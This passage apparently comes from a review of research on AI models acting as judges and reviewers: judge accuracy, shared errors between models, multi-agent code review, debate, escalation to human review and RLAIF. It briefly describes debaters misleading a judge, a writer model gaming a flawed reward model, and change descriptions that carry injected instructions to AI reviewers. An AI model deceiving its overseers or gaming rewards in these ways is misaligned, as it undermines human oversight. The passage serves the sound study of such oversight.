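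Some of the random replacements were so absurd that a judge could reasonably suspect a mistake. One reference answer, for example, named someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. Plausible replacements are more like live review, where a project's conventions may be unusual but are rarely nonsensical. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3.

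Changing the instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the random science replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible replacements.

Strictly following the reference answer isn't always desirable either, since references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges overrule a false reference and grade the answer correctly. In a working project, a reviewer could report the conflict and pass the case to a person. Neither study measured whether the judges would do this, because they could only mark an answer correct or incorrect.

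### Missing steps and invented facts

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave judges worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and others contained an invented supporting fact.

| Judge | Intact solutions flagged | Solutions with a deleted step flagged | Solutions with an invented fact flagged |
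|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges therefore passed 78 to 99% of the solutions with a missing step. The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, flagged invented facts about six times as often as missing steps. There was a similar gap in the earlier tests of omissions.

The result is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Madiraju accepts that a judge can reasonably pass a solution when the deleted step is easy to infer, because the answer still follows. Qwen2.5-3B gave the same verdict on almost everything, so its scores are little evidence of how well it detects omissions. All four models are also small, and the largest ran in a compressed form, so they are a poor guide to frontier models. Fox and colleagues' tests on medical notes are better evidence of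 a real weakness, because a reader usually can't infer a missing symptom from the rest of the note.

In another experiment, Madiraju had the same models answer questions that lacked a necessary fact. One problem gave the number of items a man named Jones had but not their price. The model replied that the total in dollars could not be determined when the only added fact was that Jones was born in Ohio, but it calculated $42 when the added fact was that he sold each item for $3. Adding a usable fact instead of an irrelevant one made the four models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the problem couldn't be answered.

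These answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because someone asking a question is entitled to supply a price. But a reviewer often receives its facts from a search or from another model, and a convenient false number can hide a gap that the reviewer would otherwise have noticed. When Gemma-4-E2B had to complete partly worked solutions, a wrong value reduced its accuracy much more than a missing one. It reached the right answer 98% of the time when a value near the end was missing, but only 35% of the time when that value was wrong.

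### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Models can learn to confirm a fact before they can supply it, as described in the theory section. Davidson and colleagues also measured how useful this is for real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score about half the time. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

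These are good results for a model that often can't recall the score, but they would make it an inefficient reviewer. If it checked 1,000 such claims and 100 were wrong, it would catch 88 of them but also reject 180 of the 900 correct ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

Davidson and colleagues tested for outdated facts with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a given position in a given week. When the song was wrong, both models were more likely to accept it if it had held that position in the previous or following week than if it was another song from the top ten.

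Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their checking. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The smallest of these, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined most requests to supply little-known facts but was less cautious when asked to check them. A reviewer therefore can't be relied on to flag cases it lacks the knowledge to judge, even if the same model would decline to answer when asked the question directly.

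### Measuring shared mistakes

A second reviewer can fill the first one's gaps only if it doesn't have the same ones. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

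CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option. It is calculated by multiplying the probabilities the two models give to each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all questions. If each model picks a single option, observed agreement is the share of questions on which they pick the same one.

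Chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and *k* is the number of options. The first term is the probability that both models choose the right option by chance, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong option by chance.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3% (0.04/3), so chance agreement is about 0.65. If they are in fact both right on 70% and give the same wrong answer on another 6%, their observed agreement is 0.76 and their CAPA is 0.31. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

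Goel and colleagues used it to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, first as multiple choice, to calculate the similarity scores, and then in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers from their own knowledge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

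The correlation of 0.84 overstates the bias, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be more accurate and so deserve higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. These correlations are still large enough to make it doubtful that choosing a judge from another company is an effective safeguard.

More capable models also make more similar mistakes. In a separate set of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that average CAPA rose with accuracy.

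Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when they differed in both.

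Kim and colleagues also graded models by whether their answers matched those of a chosen judge. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the judge had got the question wrong.

Some of this overlap would occur even between models that had learned nothing in common. Some wrong options are tempting to both people and models, so random choice among the wrong options is a low baseline. A mistake in the benchmark's answer key also makes two accurate models appear to share an error, and these mistakes account for more of the apparent errors as models improve. Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still share errors. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, both the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families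 were over 90% accurate on share prices, and their remaining failures coincided at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

### When models make different mistakes

Results are more encouraging when reviewers check a document against a written requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 cases. Each case paired one requirement with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work, and human annotators gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the requirement was met. In one simplified example, an assistant has a hidden instruction not to reveal secrets or mention the instruction itself. The assistant refuses to paste a password-like key but cites the instruction as its reason. A judge model passes the answer because of the refusal, overlooking that the assistant has disclosed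 the instruction.

Each score averages the share of met requirements and the share of unmet requirements that the judge labeled correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 on research reports, where the human annotators averaged 94.5 against the final agreed labels. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding records, where the annotators averaged 90.5. The best judges were therefore about as reliable as trained human annotators on this task.

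The models also had different weaknesses. On requirements about a coding agent's use of tools, Gemini scored 90.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1, so Gemini could have shared at most about a third of Sonnet's errors, counting met and unmet requirements equally. On requirements about planning, Sonnet scored higher than Gemini, 87.8 against 83.7.

This is compatible with the evidence of correlated errors, because two models can share far more mistakes than they would by chance and still make most of their mistakes separately. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10. If they share 30, that is three times the chance rate, but each reviewer is still right on 70 of the cases the other gets wrong. Of the 170 cases that at least one reviewer gets wrong, both get only 18% wrong.

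The type of task probably matters too. In a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models trained on similar text may have learned the same misconception. In Peng and colleagues' test, the judge is given the requirement and the evidence, but the coding records average 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words). A judge may miss a line in a record that long partly by chance, and another reading by a different model, or even the same one, might find it. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote over several verdicts improved accuracy, although each additional vote helped less.

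A second model is therefore more useful for catching errors caused by oversight than errors caused by missing knowledge. The high scores on written requirements don't conflict with the perovskite results, because the judges in the perovskite test lacked the answer, while the judges checking written requirements had all the information they needed to work it out.

### Giving the reviewer tools

A reviewer that lacks a fact can sometimes look it up. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that chooses between two answers with the help of web search and code execution. It first decides which tools might be useful, and if none seems useful, it falls back on an ordinary judge. For a factual answer, it splits the text into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support.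 For code, it can write and run additional tests. A model then reads the results and picks the better answer.

For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote pairs of long answers, and the researchers inserted errors into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time, and the tools raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt that told the judge, among other things, to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tools and 80% with them. A better prompt alone therefore gave most of the apparent benefit of search. The human annotators, who were not experts, averaged 77% when they expressed a preference.

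Across factual, coding and maths tasks, tools improved the judges' performance in many cases but not all. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may use tools better. But the system still relies on a model to interpret the tools' output, and it doesn't separately check whether a web page is reliable. If the page is wrong or the search finds the wrong page, the tool can make a mistaken verdict look better supported.

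Search is most likely to help when one source states the missing fact. The ambulance claim in Niwa and colleagues' study is an example, and their judges did much better when given the passage that settled each claim. The perovskite questions needed a calculation over the whole literature, so a few more passages would not have been enough. For those questions, a reviewer needs to run the calculation or have someone else's result to compare with.

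Instructions alone do not reliably make up for missing evidence. Madiraju told one small model to label each question, before responding, as one to answer, ask about or reject. With this instruction, the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it identified fewer contradictory questions.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Benchmarks are much less informative about a project's unstated requirements. To mark a reviewer right or wrong, researchers need a standard they can write down, so they tend to remove cases without one. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of their original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including some that depended on information the judge wouldn't have. For example, nobody can check whether a report uses the "most up-to-date" information without a specified date or source. Krumdick and colleagues had their experts write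 questions with unambiguous answers and discarded any for which the annotators couldn't settle on an answer. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but working reviewers can't discard such cases.

Even carefully built tests contain some ambiguity. Han and colleagues found that a question about the highest efficiency of a solar cell can be read as including or excluding cells that stack several light-absorbing layers, or measurements made under indoor lighting. The computed answer follows one interpretation, so a judge that wasn't told which to use will appear to make a mistake if it follows another.

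Researchers could hide a requirement from the judge and count how often it notices a violation. This would measure how well a model guesses common conventions, such as documenting public functions, but not whether it would discover that one particular customer still depends on an old file format. If neither the code nor the documents mention that customer, even a more capable model has nothing to infer this from. Human reviewers from outside the project have the same problem. For example, contractors may not know the library that the code uses. A colleague who has worked on the project for years might recognize the file format problem immediately, but a benchmark that omits such cases does not measure this advantage.

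## Tests of review systems built from several models

A *multi-agent review system* gives several model instances separate review tasks and combines their findings, often through a coordinating model. An instance is one run of a model with its own instructions and material, so the reviewers may all be copies of the same model. Dividing the work can help when a single reviewer overlooks errors because it has too much to check, but not when catching an error requires a fact that none of the instances has.

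### A code review, step by step

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes one such system. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, first tried giving a model a diff in one broad prompt that asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Its engineers concluded that a reviewer needs explicit limits on what to report, because otherwise it produces so many speculative warnings that developers learn to ignore them.

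In the system that replaced the broad prompt, a program first removes files that nobody needs to read, such as lists of dependency versions and most automatically generated code, and then chooses the reviewers. A change of up to ten lines usually gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. The full set of specialists reviews changes of more than 100 lines and changes of any size to files that handle logins or encryption.

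Up to seven specialist reviewers cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction file that coding agents read. Each has its own prompt listing what to report and what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer should report a password written into the code, but not a theoretical risk with unlikely preconditions or a problem that the change doesn't affect.

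Each specialist reads the parts of the diff relevant to its task and a shared file with background on the change. It can also search the rest of the code. The background includes the writer's description of the change, which could contain text made to look like instructions to the reviewers. The system therefore deletes any tags that would let text in the description pass as another part of the prompt.

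The specialists label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, merges duplicates and drops findings that are speculative, trivial or wrong. It reads the code to check any finding that is uncertain. It then approves the change if there are only suggestions or minor warnings, withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings form a pattern, and blocks the change if any finding is critical.

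Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $3.25 per merge request, because the system reviews a change again when its writer updates it.

These figures measure speed and cost, not accuracy. Cloudflare calls the accuracy impressive but doesn't give the system's precision or recall. Engineers used an emergency override on only 0.6% of merge requests, but they could dismiss a finding more easily by replying "won't fix", which the system treats as resolving it. The override rate also doesn't measure errors in changes that the system approved.

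The severity labels are hard to interpret too. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, 4%, but the counts in its table give the code quality reviewer 8.6%. Because the company also improved the prompts, gave the reviewers access to more code and added a filter when it divided the work, its experience doesn't show how much the division itself helped.

Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. If a change alters an interface that three other programs use, the model reviewers can point this out, but they can't confirm that someone has updated all three. They also lack the full history of why engineers designed a system as they did.

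The approval rules have no outcome for cases where the reviewers lack the information to decide. A specialist can issue a warning when it is unsure, but a single warning normally leads to approval with comments. This avoids delays when a person also reviews the change. If nobody does, the system will approve some changes it could not check.

### Evidence and a second check

*AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, an article in the engineer's newsletter Strategize Your Career, describes a similar system with a stricter rule about evidence. For each finding, a reviewer must give the location, the likely consequence, the evidence, a suggested next step and its confidence. The evidence can be official documentation, related code in the same project, or how the code behaved before the change. Checking the earlier behaviour also shows whether the change introduced the problem.

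In one case, a model reviewer found that a program left out fields required by JSON-RPC, a standard for messages between programs. The engineer had already reviewed the code but hadn't read enough of the standard to notice. The reviewer had found the standard and cited the relevant section, so the engineer could confirm the problem with a quick read. When reviewers keep reporting the same kind of problem, the engineer writes an automatic test for it, so catching it no longer depends on a model. These observations come from one person's experience, not a controlled test.

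*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) tests a system made up of a factual agent, a technical agent and a judge that filters out false alarms. The technical agent produced 56 findings on a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook, of which an expert rated 35 correct, 13 debatable and 8 wrong. Precision was 62.5% if debatable findings count as wrong.

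Precision depended heavily on the type of error. All 18 findings about invalid syntax were correct, but only 8 of the 18 about contradictions were. One of those 8 concerned a search program that reported a value was in the list even in the branch for values that weren't. Syntax has fixed rules, but what looks like a contradiction may follow a convention that the book explains elsewhere.

A judge that removes false alarms can also remove real errors. Cristescu and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, though auditing a random sample of the rejected findings would give an estimate. Their system also doesn't show the human reviewer what the judge rejected.

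### Revising feedback until it passes

A review system can also rewrite text that fails review. In *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback* (2024), one agent wrote feedback for students, and a second checked it and sent it back with suggestions if necessary. Bulut and Walsh (2026) extended this approach in *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance*, using seven specialized agents to evaluate feedback, revise it and evaluate it again.

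In one test, a system of several agents reviewed 841 pieces of model-written feedback from an assessment of professional skills. The agents checked six criteria, including whether the feedback was actionable and whether it addressed the student as "you". The system approved 99.0% of the pieces within three rounds and sent the other 1.0%, about eight pieces, to a person. The mean quality score was 5.99 out of 6.

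The system appears to have produced that score itself. Bulut and Walsh call it the "QA total", the total from the system's quality checks, and describe human experts reviewing only flagged and revised cases. The experts largely agreed with the system on those cases, although they thought some of its corrections, particularly to punctuation, were unlikely to affect students' understanding. Their review is useful evidence about the changes the system made, but it doesn't cover the feedback that the system approved unchanged, which is where any errors it missed would be.

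When a system's own evaluating agents score its output, a 99% approval rate mainly shows that the revising agents can produce output the evaluating agents approve. The system keeps revising until the evaluators approve, which may happen because the problem is gone or because they missed it. Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. For example, if an evaluator misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, independently at each reading, and the revisions never fix it, the chance that the flawed text passes at least one of three readings is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

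Bulut and Walsh also tested detection by planting violations in 180 records. The system raised no false alarms and caught between 80% and 100% of the violations, depending on the criterion, with the lowest rate for actionability. These results are more informative than the approval rate because the researchers knew which records were faulty. But planted violations of written criteria may be easier to find than flaws that a model introduces by accident.

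The single agent escalated 68.0% of records and the full seven-agent system escalated 1.0%, but this difference overstates the advantage of the seven-agent design. The single agent performed about as well on five of the six criteria and failed badly only on addressing the student directly, where 32.1% of its records passed. The 67.9% that failed would account for almost all of its escalations. A better instruction about the word "you", or a simple program that looked for it, might have closed most of the gap.

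### Forerunners from 2024

MARG (Multi-Agent Review Generation), an earlier system for reviewing scientific papers, had much of this structure. A leader assigned the tasks, workers each read a different part of the paper, and experts handled particular subtasks (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Imitation*). D'Arcy (2024) found in *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents* that discussion among several instances substantially improved the quality and specificity of the output. In the same year, CodeAgent applied a similar idea to code changes. Its model instances played roles in a software team, while a supervising agent kept their conversation on the question under review.

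Newer code review systems such as Cloudflare's depend less on conversation. Each specialist searches the project itself and reports separately to the coordinator, which keeps one reviewer's early mistake from influencing the others. The newsletter engineer also gives this as a reason for keeping reviewers independent.

An agent that sees only one part of a paper can't detect that it contradicts another part. Teo and colleagues built a system that assigns the main text and the appendix to separate agents and optionally searches related research. A single review agent then combines the findings and writes the review. The system goes through the paper several times, first to understand it and then to criticize it.

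They tested it and other systems on 1,164 altered versions of 257 published AI papers, each with a contradiction inserted by a model. To estimate how serious each contradiction was, they mapped the paper's claims and evidence and counted the steps between the altered statement and a main claim. The review systems detected a smaller share of the contradictions further from a main claim. Prioritizing main claims is sensible for a reviewer with limited space, but it lets more errors in details through.

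Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to decide whether each review had identified the contradiction. In a preliminary check, o3 recognized 86.8% of their system's correct detections, so the benchmark probably understates recall slightly. But human raters found that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, which may make them easier to spot than real errors. The benchmark also tests careful reading more than knowledge, because both halves of a contradiction are in the paper.

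### Debate before a judge

In a debate, the reviewers argue with each other instead of reporting separately. Typically, two models defend opposite verdicts on an output, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, as proponents hope, the judge can reach the right verdict without finding the error alone.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested multi-agent debate on error detection. The models had to decide whether an existing answer contained a mistake. The answers came from tasks that involved writing maths problems to given requirements, checking facts against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question was answerable. They compared competitive debate, debate in which the models seek agreement, and their own collaborative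 form. In the collaborative form, debaters add missing evidence and concede correct points, and a program checks that their quotations match the source exactly.

They scored the results with F2, a measure that combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

A reviewer with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 has an F2 score of 0.71, while one with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.54. F2 suits tasks where missed faults are worse than false alarms, but it can give high scores to reviewers that flag too much. If half the outputs are faulty, a reviewer that flags every output scores 0.83.

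For four of the six pairs of models tested, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points out of 100 below the better model working alone. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims that misled the judge. One debater, for example, called a maths problem "fundamentally flawed". Seeking agreement helped when the two models were about equally good, but when one was much better, the better one tended to give up correct verdicts to agree with the weaker one. Only the collaborative form scored higher on average than the better single model, and its advantage held when Chen, Niu and colleagues gave the single model the same number of tokens to use on repeated attempts.

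The paper also has a game-theoretic explanation. A competitive debater gains by persuading the judge, whether or not the judge's verdict is right, so there is an equilibrium in which the debater's messages contain no information about the truth and the judge does no better than without the debate. Debaters that want to agree may drop the disagreements that would have changed the verdict. If both debaters want to give the judge as much information as possible, an ideal judge can only benefit from the debate.

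This argument does not fully support the ranking that Chen, Niu and colleagues derive from it, in which collaborative debate is best and competitive debate worst. They evaluate competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two methods at their best. They also assume that collaborative debaters have the goal of informing the judge, but in practice researchers can only instruct a model to pursue that goal. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they used models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and current models may respond differently to the same instructions.

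The researchers' estimate of what collaboration could achieve should also be read with caution. They calculated that a judge who always sided with the correct debater would make 18 to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone. But the verdicts are yes or no, so two reviewers who guessed at random would disagree half the time, and one of them would then be right by chance. A perfect judge would halve their error rate even though neither reviewer knew anything, so disagreement is useful only if the judge can tell who is right.

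### Debate, voting and a single model at equal cost

Many debate systems have no judge. In the standard procedure, described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), each agent answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own. After several rounds, the system takes the majority answer. This usually does better than a single answer but uses far more computing power, so to be fair, debate should be compared with models that vote without talking and get the same number of attempts.

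*Debate or Vote* (2025) tested debate between agents against a single agent and a simple majority vote on seven benchmarks, using small models from the Qwen and Llama families. Debate beat the single agent, but in most cases the vote did about as well. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found the same with 23 open models. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers.

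| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread each other's answers in every round. Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Teams of different models scored about one point lower when they debated than when they voted.

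Ferreira and colleagues also gave the agents different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and this reduced accuracy. That is a reason to doubt that inventing a personality for each reviewer will make their mistakes more varied. It isn't evidence against specialist reviewers, whose prompts give them different things to check.

Debate also did worse in the experiment because some transcripts grew longer than the model could read at once, and the software cut them off without an error message. Debate had scored 1.8 points below voting, and fixing the problem brought it level. A review system that passes long comments between agents could have the same problem while appearing to have read everything.

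Debate between models sometimes outperforms simpler methods. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to work out product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. Debate was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote that also used ten model calls and 85.7% for a single attempt. The advantage over voting is small, and debate would have used more computing if its later calls included a transcript of earlier ones. Scale AI's *Building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* reports a much larger gain, with debate detecting 82% of incorrect answers in a dataset and a single model detecting 23%. This is a company's figure for its own method, and comparing debate with a single model doesn't separate the benefit of discussion from that of extra computing.

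Most of these experiments tested question answering, where every agent tries to produce the right answer. In review, by contrast, one reviewer may notice a real problem that the others overlook. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that majority voting can suppress a correct minority even in question answering, and this could happen often in review. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound output.

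| Rule for raising a flag | Errors caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40% | 10% |
| At least two of three agree | 35% | 3% |
| Any of the three objects | 78% | 27% |

A majority vote catches fewer of these errors than one reviewer would. Accepting an objection from any reviewer nearly doubles recall but produces many more false alarms. Systems such as Cloudflare's therefore collect all the findings and check each one, instead of voting on the whole change. This check can remove false alarms without requiring two reviewers to notice the same problem. Filtered critiques from several models can also serve as training data for a single critic.

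Unlike a vote, a debate can also pass information to the judge. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier studies found the clearest gains from debate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A specialist with access to the project's documents has this advantage over a coordinator that has read only the diff. A short exchange in which the specialist quotes the relevant rule would be more useful than several rounds of argument between models that have read the same material.

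### Deciding which cases a person should see

A system that sends only some cases to a person could choose them by the reviewer's stated confidence. In the textbook study by Cristescu and colleagues, the model's average confidence was 0.62 for correct findings and 0.43 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially, so any cut-off would have kept some false alarms or discarded some real errors. This method also misses errors the reviewer didn't notice, because they have no confidence score.

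Another option is to escalate when two models disagree. This normally means having the second model produce its own answer, which can take a lot of compute if the answer is long. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, March 2026) proposed measuring how unlikely the first model's answer is according to the second model, which takes less compute.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a second model can read the writer's answer and give the probability it would have assigned to each token. The method multiplies these probabilities, takes the *T*th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, and inverts the result:

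surprise = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*T*)

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the product is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the surprise is the inverse of that root, 10. If both probabilities were 0.9, the surprise would be about 1.1. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, a model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, so the system flags the answer. The same pass over the answer can also measure the second model's general uncertainty at each token.

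The researchers compared several signals by the probability that each gives a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5. The table covers pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points above the writer's.

| Warning signal | General knowledge | Trivia with a source text | Trivia from memory | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
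| Second model says the answer is wrong | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers differently | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Writer's answers vary over ten attempts | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model directly was little better than guessing, but its surprise at the same answers was often informative. On general knowledge, surprise did almost as well as having the second model answer the question, and took much less computation. On school maths it did much worse, so a separate answer seems worth the extra computation there. The tests used small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and didn't include long reports or code. Unusual wording can also raise surprise, which would matter more in prose than in short answers.

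The signal works when the second model has knowledge that the writer lacks. In one pair of models that answered trivia questions about equally well, the second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the writer's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to mistakes the two models share. A similarity measure such as CAPA could help choose a second model that makes different mistakes, but calculating it requires a set of questions with known answers.

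None of these rules flags an error that all the models make with confidence, the shared blind spot described in the theory section, because each rule measures either uncertainty within a model or differences between models. If the writer and the reviewer both learned a tax allowance that has since changed, they agree on the old amount with confidence, and nothing in the answer is unexpected to the reviewer.

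A person is more likely to see such a case if the output's subject, rather than the models' opinions, determines whether it goes to human review. Cloudflare already chooses its reviewers partly by subject. A publisher could require a person to check every tax figure without a current official source attached. Someone still has to know in advance which subjects need human review, and the person checking has to know the current rule or look it up.

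## Training writers and reviewers with AI feedback

A reviewer's verdict normally decides what happens to one output, but developers can also train a model on thousands of verdicts. When another model gives some or all of the verdicts, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The verdicts can train the writer to make fewer errors or a reviewer to write better comments. A mistaken verdict can do more damage in training than in ordinary review, because the model may learn to repeat the mistake.

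### One preference pair from start to finish

Training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains that this is the same next-word prediction as in the model's original training, but on a smaller and better set of texts.

Suppose a user asks the fine-tuned model whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan. The developer has the model answer twice. Answer A correctly says the call is free, and answer B says it normally costs money.

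A judge model receives a question, two answers and written principles for choosing between them. In the method described in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", and a program reads the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the program runs the prompt again with the answers in reverse order and averages the results. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

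These labels cover only the pairs that the judge has seen. The developer therefore uses them to train a reward model, which can give a score *r* to any output. For a pair with a clear winner, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

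The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the judge clearly chose A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The difference is −0.3, σ is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. If training changes the scores until A scores 1.5 higher than B, σ is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

A label of 0.6 means the judge slightly preferred A. With this label, the version of the loss used by Lee, Phatale and colleagues is lowest when σ equals 0.6, which happens when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The reward model therefore also learns how strongly the judge preferred A.

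In the last step, the writer answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the writer to increase

average reward − *β* × KL(writer, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* sets how strongly training penalizes that change. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without this penalty the writer can drift into gibberish that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

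In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the writer starts by giving A and B equally often, and A scores 0.41 higher. At *β* = 1, the trained writer gives A 60% of the time, which matches the judge's label. At *β* = 0.1, the value that Sharma and colleagues use in a simulation, it gives A 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore make the writer almost always give an answer that the judge only mildly preferred, which is useful only if the judge was right.

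Sharma and colleagues use *direct preference optimization* in their experiments. This method has the same objective but trains the writer on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Early comparisons with human feedback

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a less harmful assistant without human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", which the model used to criticize and revise its own answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Its aims included having the assistant explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, and saving time by avoiding a new round of human labelling whenever the principles changed. The training data still included human preferences, and the paper did not directly compare AI labels with human ones.

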